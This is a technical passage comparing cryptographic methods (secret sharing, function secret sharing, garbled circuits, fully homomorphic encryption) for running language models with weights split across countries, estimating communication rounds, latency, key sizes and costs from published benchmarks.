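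The number of rounds depends mainly on the number of layers, not the number of weights. BERT-Large has three times as many weights as BERT-Base but only twice as many layers, so it needs about twice as many rounds. A 12-layer model with vectors ten times as long would have roughly a hundred times as many weights in its layers and still need about 2,172 rounds. Models that send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, called experts, need extra rounds to choose the experts.

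Each pass also needs some rounds at the beginning and end. Looking up the vector for a secret token takes two rounds in Kei and Chow's system. Choosing the most likely next token requires finding another maximum, this time over the whole vocabulary. For GPT-2, which has 50,257 possible tokens, a tournament has 16 levels and takes 144 rounds, nearly as many as a layer. The holders could avoid this by sending their shares of the final scores to the user's device, which would pick the token and send it back as new shares. But the user would then see the scores for every possible token, which makes it easier to train a copy of the model.

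### Longer contexts

Each new token has a score for every token before it, so a longer context adds more scores to the tournament. Each doubling of the number of scores adds one level to the tournament in every layer, and each level takes 9 communication rounds.

| Tokens in context | Levels | Rounds for the maximum, per layer | Extra rounds in 80 layers, compared with 128 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
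| 128 | 7 | 63 | – |
| 1,024 | 10 | 90 | 2,160 |
| 131,072 | 17 | 153 | 7,200 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 180 | 9,360 |

Increasing the context from 128 tokens to a million makes it 8,192 times as long but adds only 117 rounds to a layer, about 65% of the original total. CrypTen's own softmax might grow a little more slowly. Kei and Chow report 105 rounds for 32 scores and 126 for 256, an average of 7 per doubling. If that rate continued, a million scores would take about 207 rounds, compared with 116 for 128 scores.

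The amount of data grows much faster. In prefill, doubling the prompt quadruples the number of scores. Wang and colleagues found that softmax's share of running time rose from 40% with 128 tokens to 85% with 1,024, although the longer input adds only three levels to the tournament.

The holders could also compare all pairs of scores at once. This takes a fixed number of rounds, and Knott and colleagues suggest that it should in theory be faster when the network delay is high. With 128 scores, it requires about 16,000 comparisons, which may well be worthwhile. With a million scores, it requires about a trillion comparisons for each token in each attention head, and a layer has many heads working in parallel.

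Kei and Chow avoid computing the maximum. Their version of softmax takes 41 rounds for any number of scores, which would reduce the total for a layer from 181 to 106. They tested it on text of only 128 tokens, and it would need changes for very long contexts because it starts by giving each of the n scores a weight of 1/n. With a million scores, their number format would round that weight to zero.

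## Protocols that need fewer rounds, and what they cost instead

Conversion-based sharing takes about 181 rounds per layer, mostly because the holders work out comparisons bit by bit. Function secret sharing (FSS) reduces this to roughly 100 rounds, but uses up hundreds of gigabytes of keys for one short prompt. Garbled circuits need only a few rounds for a computation of any depth, but would send almost a petabyte of data per token. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) needs no exchanges while the model runs, and since November 2026 a public system has used it to produce about two tokens per second. That system hides the user's prompt but not the weights. Several countries could in principle hide the weights too by sharing a decryption key, but hiding them makes every multiplication require more computation.

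### Function secret sharing

In conversion-based sharing, each holder has a different share of a number, and both know the function they want to apply to it. In function secret sharing (FSS), each holder instead has a different share of the function, and both know the same masked number, which is the secret plus a random mask that neither knows. A third party called the dealer prepares the function shares, or keys, before the query arrives.

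Suppose the secret digit is 7 and the holders need to find out whether it is 5 or more. As before, they keep only the last digit of every sum.

1. The dealer picks two random masks, 6 for the input and 4 for the output.
2. The dealer writes a table with an entry for every possible masked input. A masked input of 3 means that the digit is 7, because 7 + 6 = 13. The answer is yes, or 1, so the dealer adds the output mask and writes 5 in position 3.
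3. The dealer splits each entry into two shares and sends one table of shares to each country. In position 3, country A gets 8 and country B gets 7.
4. When the query arrives, both holders know the masked digit, 3. Each looks up position 3 in its own table without sending anything.
5. They exchange the two shares and add them. The sum is 15, so the masked answer is 5.

Neither holder knows that the output mask is 4, so neither learns that the answer is 1. They can use the masked answer directly as the input to the next operation (called a gate). Each gate takes one exchange, no matter how complicated the function in its table is.

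For numbers of realistic size, the table would be far too long, with about a million billion entries for 50 bits. *Sigma*, by Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, uses a compressed key for comparisons instead. Each holder's key contains a random seed that the holder can expand into a tree with one branch for every possible input. The two holders' trees are identical except along the branch that leads to a secret threshold, so their results cancel out everywhere else. Each holder only has to follow the branch for the masked input, which takes a few dozen encryption operations. By the formula in *Sigma*, the key for a 50-bit comparison is about 700 bytes.

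Smaller tables are still useful for other functions. To compute e⁻ˣ, Gupta and colleagues split a 16-bit number into an upper and a lower half, look up the exponential of each half, and multiply the results. This takes two tables of 256 entries each instead of one with 65,536. For GELU, they correct ReLU near zero, as Kei and Chow do, but look up the correction in another 256-entry table instead of computing it from sine waves.

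The table below compares the number of rounds for one layer with 128 tokens. The FSS column adds up the exchanges in the protocols Gupta and colleagues describe, including the one that opens each masked result. The total is probably a little high, since an implementation can merge some exchanges.

| Step | Conversion-based sharing | FSS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six matrix products | 6 | 30 |
| Softmax | 116 | 30 |
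| GELU | 19 | 5 |
| Two normalisations | 40 | 36 |
| **Total** | **181** | **about 100** |

Most of the saving is in softmax. A comparison takes one round instead of 8, so finding the largest of 128 scores takes 14 rounds instead of 63. But the matrix products take 30 rounds instead of 6, because the holders exchange messages to truncate each product.

CrypTen avoids those messages when there are two holders, but Gupta and colleagues reject its shortcut because other researchers have shown that it doesn't meet the standard definition of security. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FSS, since a conversion-based system with secure truncation would need more than 181 rounds.

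### The keys and the dealer

The holders can use each key only once, for the same reason they can use a Beaver triple only once. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, Gupta and colleagues needed 272 GB of keys for a single pass over 128 tokens. Their dealer generated the keys in 22 seconds on a GPU, but sending them over a 9.4-gigabit-per-second link would take 231 seconds. The computation itself took 27 seconds.

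Some of this material may be reusable. The holders multiply matrices using something much like a Beaver triple, and they can keep the same mask on the weights as long as the mask on the other factor is new each time. If the 272 GB includes shares of the weight mask, those shares take up about 54 GB at 8 bytes per weight. The other 218 GB is 1.7 GB per token, so a 500-token answer would need about 850 GB of new keys. Delivering the keys for one token over the 136 MB per second London–Sydney connection described earlier would take more than 12 seconds.

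The dealer can deliver the keys during off-peak hours, but the transfer still costs money. Huang and colleagues found that generating and distributing keys accounts for most of the money and energy that FSS requires. At an assumed price of 5 cents per gigabyte, sending the 272 GB of keys for one short prompt to a small model would cost about $14.

Gupta and colleagues designed *Sigma* for a company that owns a model, and so already knows its weights, serving a customer who owns the data. FSS can also hide the weights from both holders. The developer would add a random mask to every weight and give both holders the masked version. The protocol then runs as before.

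The dealer is the weak point of this arrangement. It knows the mask, so it can recover the whole model if it gets the masked weights from either country. The two holders could also recover the mask by combining their keys, so any two of the three parties can read the weights. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) therefore classifies *Sigma* as a three-party system, although only two parties compute.

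A developer could put the dealer in a third country without adding delay during a query, because the dealer finishes its work before the query starts. The developer could also act as the dealer, since it already knows the weights. But a dealer needs the mask on the weights for as long as the service runs, because it has to keep making keys that fit that mask. If it generates the mask from a random seed, a thief would need only the seed, which could be as short as 16 bytes, and one copy of the masked weights to recover the weights.

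The holders can generate the keys together under MPC instead of using a dealer, but this requires much more work in the offline phase. *Sigma* also assumes that everyone follows the protocol, so it does not protect against a dealer who sends faulty keys.

### Garbled circuits

With garbled circuits, the number of rounds does not depend on the depth of the computation. One holder, the garbler, encrypts an entire circuit of logic gates, and the other, the evaluator, works through it alone:

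1. For every wire in the circuit, the garbler picks two random labels, one that stands for 0 and one that stands for 1.
2. For every AND gate, the garbler encrypts the correct output label under each combination of input labels.
3. The evaluator receives one label for each input wire. For its own inputs, it uses a protocol called oblivious transfer, which gives it the right labels without telling the garbler which ones it asked for.
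4. With one label per input wire, the evaluator can decrypt exactly one output label at each gate. It carries on gate by gate, without knowing whether a label stands for 0 or 1.
5. At the end, the two parties translate the output labels back into bits.

All the encrypted gates travel in one direction, so neither party waits for a reply between gates. The method can also hide the weights from both parties. Each holder enters its own shares, and the circuit adds them up in encrypted form.

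The drawback of garbled circuits is the amount of data they send. Kumar and colleagues note that each label takes 16 bytes but represents a single bit, so numbers become 128 times as large. With the usual optimisations, XOR gates require no data to be sent, and each AND gate requires two ciphertexts, or 32 bytes in total. The garbler also has to encrypt a new circuit for every input, because reusing one would be insecure.

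Multiplying two 64-bit numbers and keeping the lowest 64 bits of the result takes about 64² = 4,096 AND gates. For a vector of 4,096 numbers and a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the total is:

**16.8 million multiplications × 4,096 gates × 32 bytes ≈ 2.2 TB**

Sending the garbled circuit for one matrix product and one token takes 37 minutes at 1 GB per second. With Beaver triples, each holder sends about 33 KB for the same product, once they have exchanged the masked weights. Using 8-bit inputs would shrink the garbled circuit, but only to 80 GB, because a multiplication and the addition that follows still take around 150 gates.

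In a model with 7 billion weights, nearly every weight is used in one multiplication per token. With 64-bit numbers, the garbler would have to send about 900 TB for each token, which would take five hours even at 50 GB per second.

Garbled circuits make more sense for the steps that take many rounds but involve few numbers. To find the largest of 128 scores, a circuit has to add up the shares of each score, compare the scores in pairs and keep the larger of each. That takes about 190 gates per score, or 0.8 MB in total. A model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer, like the smallest Llama 2, would need about 0.8 GB per token for all its maximums.

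Conversion-based sharing takes 63 rounds per layer to compute the maximum, which adds up to 159 seconds of waiting per token between Virginia and London. A garbled circuit with two rounds per layer would cut this to about 5 seconds, and the garbler could send the 0.8 GB in advance. This could be a good tradeoff for holders on different continents.

### Fully homomorphic encryption

FHE avoids exchanges by having one computer do all the work on encrypted values. In the usual arrangement, described by Zhu and colleagues, the user's device generates a secret key for decryption, a public key for encryption and a set of evaluation keys. It keeps the secret key and sends the others to the server. The evaluation keys let the server calculate on encrypted values without being able to read them. The device then encrypts the prompt, the server runs the model on it, and the device decrypts the result.

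The most common scheme for neural networks, CKKS, packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and calculates with all of them at once. Every ciphertext contains a small random error, and a server can do only a limited number of multiplications in a row before it has to refresh the ciphertext, a step called bootstrapping. Bootstrapping requires no messages, but it takes a lot of computation. According to Huang and colleagues, earlier work found that it takes up most of a neural network's running time.

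CKKS can only add and multiply, so the server has to approximate GELU and softmax with polynomials. Computing an exact maximum is even harder, since each comparison needs its own approximation and a lot of bootstrapping. The system that Huang and colleagues tested on BERT replaces the maximum with a constant.

Until recently, all this made encrypted language models very slow. *EncryptedLLM*, an academic system for GPT-2, ran more than 200 times faster on GPUs than on ordinary processors. BERT-Base is tiny by today's standards, but Huang and colleagues could not fit its largest matrix product into their GPU's memory and had to estimate its running time.

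On 30 November 2026 Belfort, which grew out of a cryptography group at the Belgian university KU Leuven, released Bel-0. It runs Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. De Poorter, Belfort's chief executive, reports in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (2026) that Bel-0 starts answering within five seconds and then produces about two tokens per second. De Poorter puts this at more than 20 times the speed of the best academic prototypes, which would mean that those take at least 10 seconds per token.

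Belfort's *Current limitations* gives a slightly lower speed, 1.7 tokens per second, and lists several restrictions:

- The prompt and answer together can have at most 513 tokens, and the prompt at most 128.
- Each conversation consists of one prompt and one answer.
- The system handles one user at a time.
- The server does not prove that it ran the right model or calculated correctly.

*Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Bel-0 is about 70 times slower than a normal chatbot. It also costs around 600 times as much to run, according to a *WIRED* article summarised in 4Nieuws' *Belfort AI* (2026).

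The public demo is much less private than the underlying method. All its users share one secret key, and Belfort has published the seed that generates it, so anyone who intercepts an encrypted prompt can read it. Belfort chose a shared key for simplicity, because the server needs about 45 GB of evaluation keys for every secret key. 4Nieuws, citing *WIRED*, adds that the secret key is on Belfort's own server. Some testers have already run Bel-0 with their own keys.

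Faisal explains that Bel-0's server chooses each token while the token is still encrypted, so the server can start on the next one without waiting for the user's device to decrypt anything. This is particularly useful for computing across borders.

Bel-0 and the systems before it don't protect the weights from the server, though, which holds them in readable form. This does no harm with Llama, whose weights anyone can download, but a developer with secret weights would still have to trust the server.

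### Encrypting the weights and sharing the key

The developer could encrypt the weights too, and split the decryption key between countries instead of splitting the weights themselves:

1. Key holders in several countries generate a secret key together, so that each has a share and nobody ever has the whole key. They publish the matching public key and evaluation keys.
2. The developer encrypts the weights with the public key and sends them to a single datacenter.
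3. The user's device encrypts the prompt with the same public key.
4. The datacenter runs the model without contacting anyone.
5. It sends the encrypted token to the key holders. Each one partly decrypts it with its own share and sends the result to the user's device, which combines the parts.

Step 5 is called threshold decryption. It can be shown with small numbers, this time keeping the last two digits of every result. Suppose the secret key is 37, with a share of 12 in country A and 25 in country B. A ciphertext is a pair of numbers, and anyone who knows the whole key can decrypt it with this formula:

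**message = first number + second number × key**

The pair (96, 3) decrypts to 96 + 3 × 37 = 207, or 7. Neither country holds the whole key, 37. Country A multiplies 3 by its share, 12, to get 36, and country B multiplies 3 by its share, 25, to get 75. The user's device adds both results to 96 and also gets 207.

This example is insecure, because anyone who saw the 3 and the 36 could divide 36 by 3 to find A's share of the key. In practice, each holder adds a random error to its result, large enough to hide the share but small enough to disappear when the device rounds the answer. Real keys and ciphertexts are also long lists of numbers.

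The key holders don't need to exchange anything with one another, so each token crosses the borders about once. If the datacenter chooses the next token in encrypted form, as Bel-0 does, it could send the whole answer for decryption at the end. But it couldn't detect when the answer was finished, so it would have to generate a fixed number of tokens.

This design hides the weights from the datacenter and from any incomplete group of key holders, but only if the holders are careful about what they decrypt. They can't tell an encrypted weight from an encrypted token, so the datacenter could steal the model by posing as a user and sending them ciphertexts full of weights to decrypt. With the settings that Huang and colleagues used, one ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers, so 8 billion weights fit into about 244,000 ciphertexts. If the holders decrypted 1.7 ciphertexts per second, the rate at which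 Bel-0 produces tokens, the datacenter would have the entire model in about 40 hours.

The holders therefore need evidence that each ciphertext came from the model. Belfort's system doesn't provide such proofs. The holders could instead have a second datacenter in another country run the same calculation, and decrypt only if the two encrypted results match exactly. This would double the computation, which might still be less than proofs would require, and would add no rounds inside the model.

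### The price of multiplying two encrypted values

Encrypting the weights makes the computation itself more expensive. If the weight w is readable, the server can multiply it by a ciphertext (a₀, a₁) by multiplying both numbers by w. If the weight is encrypted too, as (b₀, b₁), the server has to multiply out two brackets that each contain the secret key s:

**(a₀ + a₁s)(b₀ + b₁s) = a₀b₀ + (a₀b₁ + a₁b₀)s + a₁b₁s²**

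This takes four multiplications instead of two, and the result has three parts instead of two. To get back to two parts, the server uses an evaluation key in a step called relinearisation, which usually takes much longer than the four multiplications. The server can save time by adding up many products first and relinearising only the total.

Existing systems already multiply encrypted values by each other in attention, where the queries, keys and values all depend on the encrypted prompt. Encrypting the weights would require the same for the large weight matrices, which account for most of the multiplications. Leaving the prompt unencrypted would help only at the very start, because everything the model computes from encrypted weights is also encrypted.

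Encrypted weights also need far more memory. In the CKKS setup that Kumar and colleagues used, a ciphertext of a few hundred kilobytes holds up to 4,096 numbers. At 400 KB per ciphertext, each weight takes about 100 bytes instead of the usual two, so Llama 3.1 8B would grow from 16 GB to 800 GB. That might just fit in the roughly 1.5 TB of combined memory on eight B200 GPUs, but a model with 70 billion weights would need 7 TB.

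A small demonstration of encrypted weights, *fhe-llm-demo*, already exists. Neither the question nor the weights are ever readable on the server. The model is tiny, with vectors of 16 numbers and a vocabulary of 65 tokens, and it can answer only the 20 questions it memorised in training. The demonstration provides very little evidence about the speed of a full-size model, and it does not test a key split between countries.

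The possible gain is easier to estimate. The table shows how long a lone user would wait per token for messages between two countries, using a 32-layer model like Llama 3.1 8B. It leaves out the time spent on computation and data transfer.

| Protocol | Rounds per token | Frankfurt–Zurich | Virginia–London | London–Sydney |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversion-based sharing | about 5,800 | 52 s | 7.6 min | 24 min |
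| FSS | about 3,200 | 29 s | 4.3 min | 13 min |
| FHE with a shared key | 1 | 0.01 s | 0.08 s | 0.25 s |

Bel-0 takes about 0.6 seconds per token with unencrypted weights. Between Virginia and London, it would still be a better choice than FSS for a single user even if encrypting the weights made it 400 times slower. Between Frankfurt and Zurich, FSS becomes the better choice once the slowdown exceeds about 50 times.

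FHE looks less attractive for a service with many users. Holders who use FSS can process a large batch in the same number of rounds as a single request, while Bel-0 occupies eight GPUs for each request. Belfort estimates that, if the weights are readable, several users could share one B200 at 2,800 tokens per dollar, and it plans to offer this in 2027.

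## Controlled comparisons on simulated networks

Published speeds for private language models are hard to compare because the tests differ in many ways. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs among their 62 systems and found only one pair with directly comparable headline results. Those two were comparable because one team had rebuilt the other's system. In 1,422 pairs, the systems clearly differ in how many parties take part or what kind of cheating they guard against.

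Huang and colleagues isolated the effect of distance by running the same models on the same hardware and changing only the network. They tested conversion-based sharing and FSS, with FHE for comparison.

### How the test worked

Huang and colleagues ran both parties on one machine, so no messages travelled over a real long-distance network. They calculated the network time from the number of rounds and the message sizes, for the three 70-millisecond networks described earlier (70 MB, 1 GB and 50 GB per second) and for two with an RTT of 0.02 milliseconds (1 GB and 50 GB per second). They treated the long-distance networks as the main case because it is hard to prevent servers in one place from colluding.

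The tests covered four models. BERT-Base has 12 layers, while BERT-Tiny has 2 layers and 4.4 million weights. ResNet-20 and ResNet-50 are image classifiers with 20 and 50 layers. None of the four generates text, so each result covers a single pass through the model.

Two of the networks have the same bandwidth, 50 GB per second, and differ only in delay. The table shows the online time for a single query on each.

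| Model | Conversion-based, 0.02 ms | Conversion-based, 70 ms | FSS, 0.02 ms | FSS, 70 ms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-Tiny | 0.15 s | 32 s | 0.26 s | 5.6 s |
| BERT-Base | 5.2 s | 182 s | 1.3 s | 33 s |
| ResNet-20 | 0.033 s | 14 s | 0.017 s | 6.9 s |
| ResNet-50 | 0.97 s | 36 s | 0.84 s | 16 s |

With conversion-based sharing, the longer delay makes BERT-Base 35 times slower and ResNet-20 424 times slower. ResNet-20 has the highest ratio because it requires so little computation, but its query takes only 14 seconds longer, while BERT-Base's takes 177 seconds longer. These ratios are a poor guide to larger models, because a model with more weights but the same number of layers would have a smaller ratio and about the same extra wait.

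FHE with readable weights took an estimated 149 seconds to run BERT-Base on every network. At 70 milliseconds of latency, this was faster than conversion-based sharing but much slower than FSS. The comparison is now out of date because Bel-0 runs a far larger model in about 0.6 seconds per token, though on eight newer GPUs.

### Working back to the number of rounds

Since the delay in these results comes from a calculation, dividing the extra time by the extra delay recovers the number of round trips:

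**round trips = (time at 70 ms − time at 0.02 ms) ÷ 0.06998 s**

For BERT-Base with conversion-based sharing, this is (182 − 5.2) ÷ 0.06998 = 2,526, or about 210 per layer.

| Model | Layers | Conversion-based: total | Per layer | FSS: total | Per layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-Tiny | 2 | 455 | 228 | 76 | 38 |
| BERT-Base | 12 | 2,526 | 210 | 453 | 38 |
| ResNet-20 | 20 | 200 | 10 | 98 | 5 |
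| ResNet-50 | 50 | 501 | 10 | 217 | 4 |

BERT-Tiny's higher figure per layer probably comes from a fixed number of round trips at the beginning and end of the model. BERT-Base has 10 more layers and needs 2,071 more round trips, or 207 per extra layer. That leaves about 40 round trips that don't depend on the number of layers.

The image models are a good test of the earlier count from protocol descriptions. A typical ResNet layer is a multiplication followed by a ReLU. The count gives one round for the multiplication and nine for the ReLU, and the total of 10 per layer is exactly what the timings imply for both models. This match also suggests that Huang and colleagues counted a full RTT for every round of conversion-based sharing.

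The earlier count for a transformer layer was 181 rounds, about 14% below the 210 implied by the timings. GELU could account for much of the difference. The count assumed Kei and Chow's method for GELU, which takes 19 rounds, but the number varies widely between methods. *VeilTune* (2026), a system for fine-tuning language models under MPC, uses one comparison and six rounds of multiplication, or about 14 rounds. *Nimbus* (2024), whose system combines MPC with homomorphic encryption, lists between 24 and 65 rounds for its own system and two others.

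The gap is larger for FSS. The protocol descriptions add up to about 100 exchanges per layer, but the timings correspond to only 38 round trips. The software may merge exchanges or skip some of the messages for truncation. The calculation may also have counted only a one-way trip when both parties send at once, in which case 38 round trips would be 76 exchanges. With 32 layers, the wait per token between Virginia and London would be 1.6 minutes at 38 round trips per layer, instead of the 4.3 minutes estimated earlier.

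Some papers give much lower counts because they define a round differently. Zhu and colleagues list only 30 rounds per layer for BLB, another system that combines MPC with homomorphic encryption. BLB takes its softmax from BumbleBee, and they count it as 18 rounds for 128 tokens. *Nimbus* gives 70 rounds for the same softmax at that length. The lower figure counts each level of the tournament for the maximum as one round, although the comparison at each level takes several. Delay estimates need the higher figure, because the parties have to wait for every exchange.

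### What batching does

For conversion-based sharing on the two fast networks, the longer delay slows queries by a factor of 35 to 424, depending on the model. With batches of 128 queries, the slowdown falls to a factor of 1.34 to 5.58.

The delay adds almost the same amount of time to a batch as to a single query. Based on the reported throughput, a batch of 128 BERT-Base queries takes about 261 seconds with a 0.02-millisecond delay and 441 seconds with a 70-millisecond delay. The longer delay adds 180 seconds to the batch, or 1.4 seconds per query, compared with 177 seconds for a query run alone. For FSS, it adds about 33 seconds to a batch and 32 to a single query.

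Batching helps FSS less because FSS has fewer rounds whose delay the inputs in a batch can share. On the fast long-distance network, batching raised BERT-Base throughput 51-fold for conversion-based sharing and 25-fold for FSS. The gain for FSS fell to 6.4-fold when Huang and colleagues included the offline phase.

Bandwidth hardly matters for a single user but becomes critical with large batches. The table shows BERT-Base with conversion-based sharing at a round-trip time of 70 milliseconds.

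| Bandwidth | Time for a single query | Throughput in batches of 128 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 GB per second | 182 s | 0.29 queries per second |
| 1 GB per second | 186 s | 0.15 queries per second |
| 70 MB per second | 232 s | 0.02 queries per second |

Cutting the bandwidth by a factor of about 700 makes a single query only 27% slower but reduces the output of the large batch by more than 90%. A service for many users therefore needs both a very fast link and enough simultaneous queries to fill its batches.

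The parties' processors also use power while they wait for communication. This idle time took up to nearly half of the energy for the two smallest models. The processors could work on other queries while waiting, but Huang and colleagues note that earlier attempts at this gained little on slow networks, where the waits are too long to fill.

### Preparation, stalls and the bill

FSS is much faster than conversion-based sharing once a query arrives, but it can be slower overall when offline preparation is included. For a single BERT-Base query at 70 MB per second, including preparation raises the time from 47 to 301 seconds for FSS and from 232 to 243 seconds for conversion-based sharing. On the 50 GB per second link, FSS is still much faster with preparation included, taking 38 seconds compared with 183.

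The cause is the size of the keys. The timings imply about 17 GB of keys for one query of 128 tokens, which is close to the 16.8 GB of disk space that Huang and colleagues report. Even reading the keys from disk can be a bottleneck. With a disk and a network that each ran at 1 GB per second, the online phase of a single query took 47% longer, and batch throughput fell to 12% of its previous level. Using several fast disks in parallel would largely solve this.

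Huang and colleagues simulated 200 jobs arriving at random, on average one every 10 seconds, to see what happens when keys run out. Each job was a batch of 128 images for ResNet-20, and the whole set needed about 3.8 TB of keys. When the stored keys ran out, a job could wait more than 300 seconds. This roughly matches the time needed to send the keys for one batch, since 19 GB takes 271 seconds at 70 MB per second.

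A larger store of keys only postpones the stall if queries keep arriving faster than the dealer can supply new ones.

Data transfer also accounts for most of the cost. Huang and colleagues use a cloud price of 2 cents per gigabyte for the fastest links. At the volumes implied by their timings, a BERT-Base query would cost about 37 cents in transfer charges with FSS and 8 cents with conversion-based sharing. The GPU server for the FHE version would cost about 15 cents per query. The fastest links also cost about $85 an hour, so they make sense only for a busy service.

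The transfer charge depends on how much data the parties send, whereas the waiting time depends on how many rounds they need. A protocol that halves the rounds but doubles the data would help a lone user while making a large batch slower and more expensive.

### Sharing among dozens of holders

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested groups of 11, 21, 31 and 63 share holders in *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning*. Their system uses Shamir sharing, in which each holder gets one point on a random curve and the secret is the curve's height at another agreed position. Enough points determine the curve, but too few reveal nothing about the secret.

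Packed sharing puts several secrets on the same curve, so the holders can process all of them with roughly the traffic of one. In return, the system can withstand fewer colluding holders. In this design:

**colluding holders tolerated = (number of holders − 1) ÷ 2 − secrets per curve + 1**

With 21 holders, ordinary Shamir sharing tolerates 10 colluders. Packing 4 secrets per curve reduces this to 7, and packing 8 reduces it to 3. For model weights split between countries, packing 8 secrets per curve could make a group of 21 no safer against collusion than a group of 7 without packing.

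To multiply, each holder sends a masked result to a lead holder, which combines the results and sends back new shares. A round therefore lasts as long as the round trip between the lead and the holder farthest from it. If the lead were in London and the others in Virginia, São Paulo and Sydney, each round would take 247 milliseconds, regardless of the delay between São Paulo and Sydney.

The number of rounds doesn't depend on the number of holders, but packing adds rounds. A ReLU takes about 12, compared with 8 in an earlier system without packing.

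Zhang and colleagues ran the software on 11 cloud servers and used a Linux tool to impose a round-trip time of 40 milliseconds and a bandwidth of 100 megabits (12.5 MB) per second. The table shows their times for AlexNet, an image classifier.

| Holders | Colluders tolerated | Online, earlier system | Online, packed | Offline, packed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 3 | 22 s | 31 s | 35 s |
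| 21 | 3 | 36 s | 29 s | 46 s |
| 31 | 3 | 46 s | 30 s | 66 s |
| 63 | 3 | 86 s | 33 s | 130 s |
| 63 | 20 | 107 s | 45 s | 119 s |

With 11 holders, packing makes the online phase slower, because few values can be packed together and the extra work outweighs the savings. With 63 holders, the packed system is more than twice as fast as the earlier one. Its online time hardly changes as holders are added, provided the number of tolerated colluders stays at three. Preparation takes nearly four times as long for 63 holders as for 11.

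Distance explains only a small part of these times. VGG16, the largest model in the study, took about 240 seconds online with 21 or 31 holders. Applying the paper's formulas to its 16 layers gives roughly 330 rounds, or 13 seconds of delay at 40 milliseconds each. Most of the rest probably comes from limited bandwidth, particularly on the lead's link, which carries everyone's messages. A faster connection for the lead might help more than moving the holders closer together.

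The results are encouraging for a developer who wants more than two or three countries to hold shares. But Zhang and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and a transformer would require far more data to be sent and many more rounds of communication. They also tested only semi-honest parties, and the system offers no protection if a government orders the share holder in its country to cheat.

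### From a fixed delay to a real route

Huang and colleagues tested no delay above 70 milliseconds, but longer routes are easy to estimate with their model. The table combines the round trips implied by their BERT-Base timings with the delays Microsoft measured, assuming a bandwidth of 50 GB per second.

| Route | RTT | Conversion-based, single query | FSS, single query | Conversion-based, batches of 128 |
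| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frankfurt–Zurich | 9 ms | 28 s | 5 s | 0.45 queries per second |
| Virginia–London | 79 ms | 205 s | 37 s | 0.28 queries per second |
| London–Sydney | 247 ms | 629 s | 113 s | 0.14 queries per second |

Moving from Frankfurt–Zurich to London–Sydney makes a single user wait about 22 times as long but cuts the output of large batches by only about two thirds.

These estimates are probably optimistic because they assume that every message gets the full bandwidth immediately. To fill a 50 GB per second link at an RTT of 70 milliseconds, the sender needs to keep 3.5 GB in transit. With the 32 MiB windows that Kumar and colleagues used, that would take more than 100 parallel connections.

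The calculation also leaves out lost packets. A single BERT-Base query with conversion-based sharing sends about 3 GB, or 2 million packets of 1,460 bytes. At the loss rate that Verizon measured between London and New York, the query would lose about 185 packets. If each loss delayed the computation by one round trip, the query would take 13 seconds longer, an increase of 7%. A batch of 128 would lose about 24,000 packets, so most of the rounds that carry a lot of data would probably have at least one delay.

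Real delays also vary from one message to the next. A round ends only when the last message arrives, so an occasional slow message holds up the whole computation even though it makes little difference to the average RTT. The Linux tool that Zhang and colleagues used sends real messages between real machines, so their times include some of the overhead that a pure calculation misses. However, the delay they imposed was constant, and they did not test sudden changes of route. A detour like the one that raised the RTT between Singapore and Sydney from 93 to 176 milliseconds would add three and a half minutes to a BERT-Base query with conversion-based sharing.

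## Benchmarks of language models and the networks they assume

The largest language model that Huang and colleagues tested has 110 million weights. Other groups have run models with 6 to 13 billion weights under MPC, and their headline times range from 3 seconds to 8 minutes. Differences between protocols explain only part of this range, because the groups also timed different things and called very different networks "WAN".

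### Models with billions of weights

PUMA, which Dong and colleagues first described in 2023, comes closest to what a developer would need to split weights between countries. The model's owner splits every weight into three random pieces and gives each of three servers a different pair, so no server can read the model alone, but any two together can. The servers should therefore belong to different cloud companies. The user splits the prompt among them in the same way. With 64-bit pieces, each server stores about 110 GB for a model with 7 billion weights. With the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA and a prompt of 8 tokens, PUMA took less than five minutes to produce one token.

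Gupta and colleagues reached much shorter times with FSS and GPUs. With 128-token prompts and two machines with one Nvidia A6000 GPU each, Llama 2 7B took 27 seconds and the 13-billion-weight version took 44 seconds. The machines exchanged 12.35 GB and 19.33 GB respectively, over a link with a bandwidth of about 1.2 GB per second and a delay of 0.05 milliseconds. The smaller model takes 0.37 seconds without any protection, so the protocol is 73 times slower even when the machines are very close together, and that excludes the time to deliver the keys.

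*BumbleBee* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that needs neither a dealer nor GPUs. One party holds the weights in plaintext, the other holds the prompt, and they multiply matrices using homomorphic encryption. The tests used two cloud machines, each with 64 virtual processors, connected by a 1-gigabit link with a delay of 0.5 milliseconds. LLaMA-7B took 7.96 minutes to produce one token from an 8-token prompt, and the parties exchanged 6.27 GB.

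Multiplying by the weight matrices took about two thirds of that time. Hiding the weights from both parties would roughly double this part, because each party would have to multiply its share of the data by the other party's share of the weights, which takes two encrypted products instead of one. A token would then take about 13 minutes.

*FuseFSS*, from 2026, is the newest of the FSS systems. It keeps most of *Sigma* but replaces the hand-written protocols for functions such as GELU with compiler-generated ones. On two recent Nvidia workstation GPUs, LLaMA-7B took 8.9 seconds for 64 tokens with *FuseFSS* and 10.9 seconds with *Sigma*. The paper treats the weights as public by default, although the method also works with shared weights.

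*PermLLM* (2024) reports the shortest time for generating text. Two parties ran ChatGLM-6B, a Chinese model with 6 billion weights, at about 3 seconds per token.

| System | Parties | Model | What the time covers | Time | Who can read the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dong and colleagues, PUMA | 3 | LLaMA-7B | one token after a prompt of 8 | under 5 min | no single server |
| Gupta and colleagues, *Sigma* | 2 and a dealer | Llama 2 7B | one pass over 128 tokens | 27 s | the owner |
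| Gupta and colleagues, *Sigma* | 2 and a dealer | Llama 2 13B | one pass over 128 tokens | 44 s | the owner |
| *PermLLM* | 2 | ChatGLM-6B | each generated token | about 3 s | the owner |
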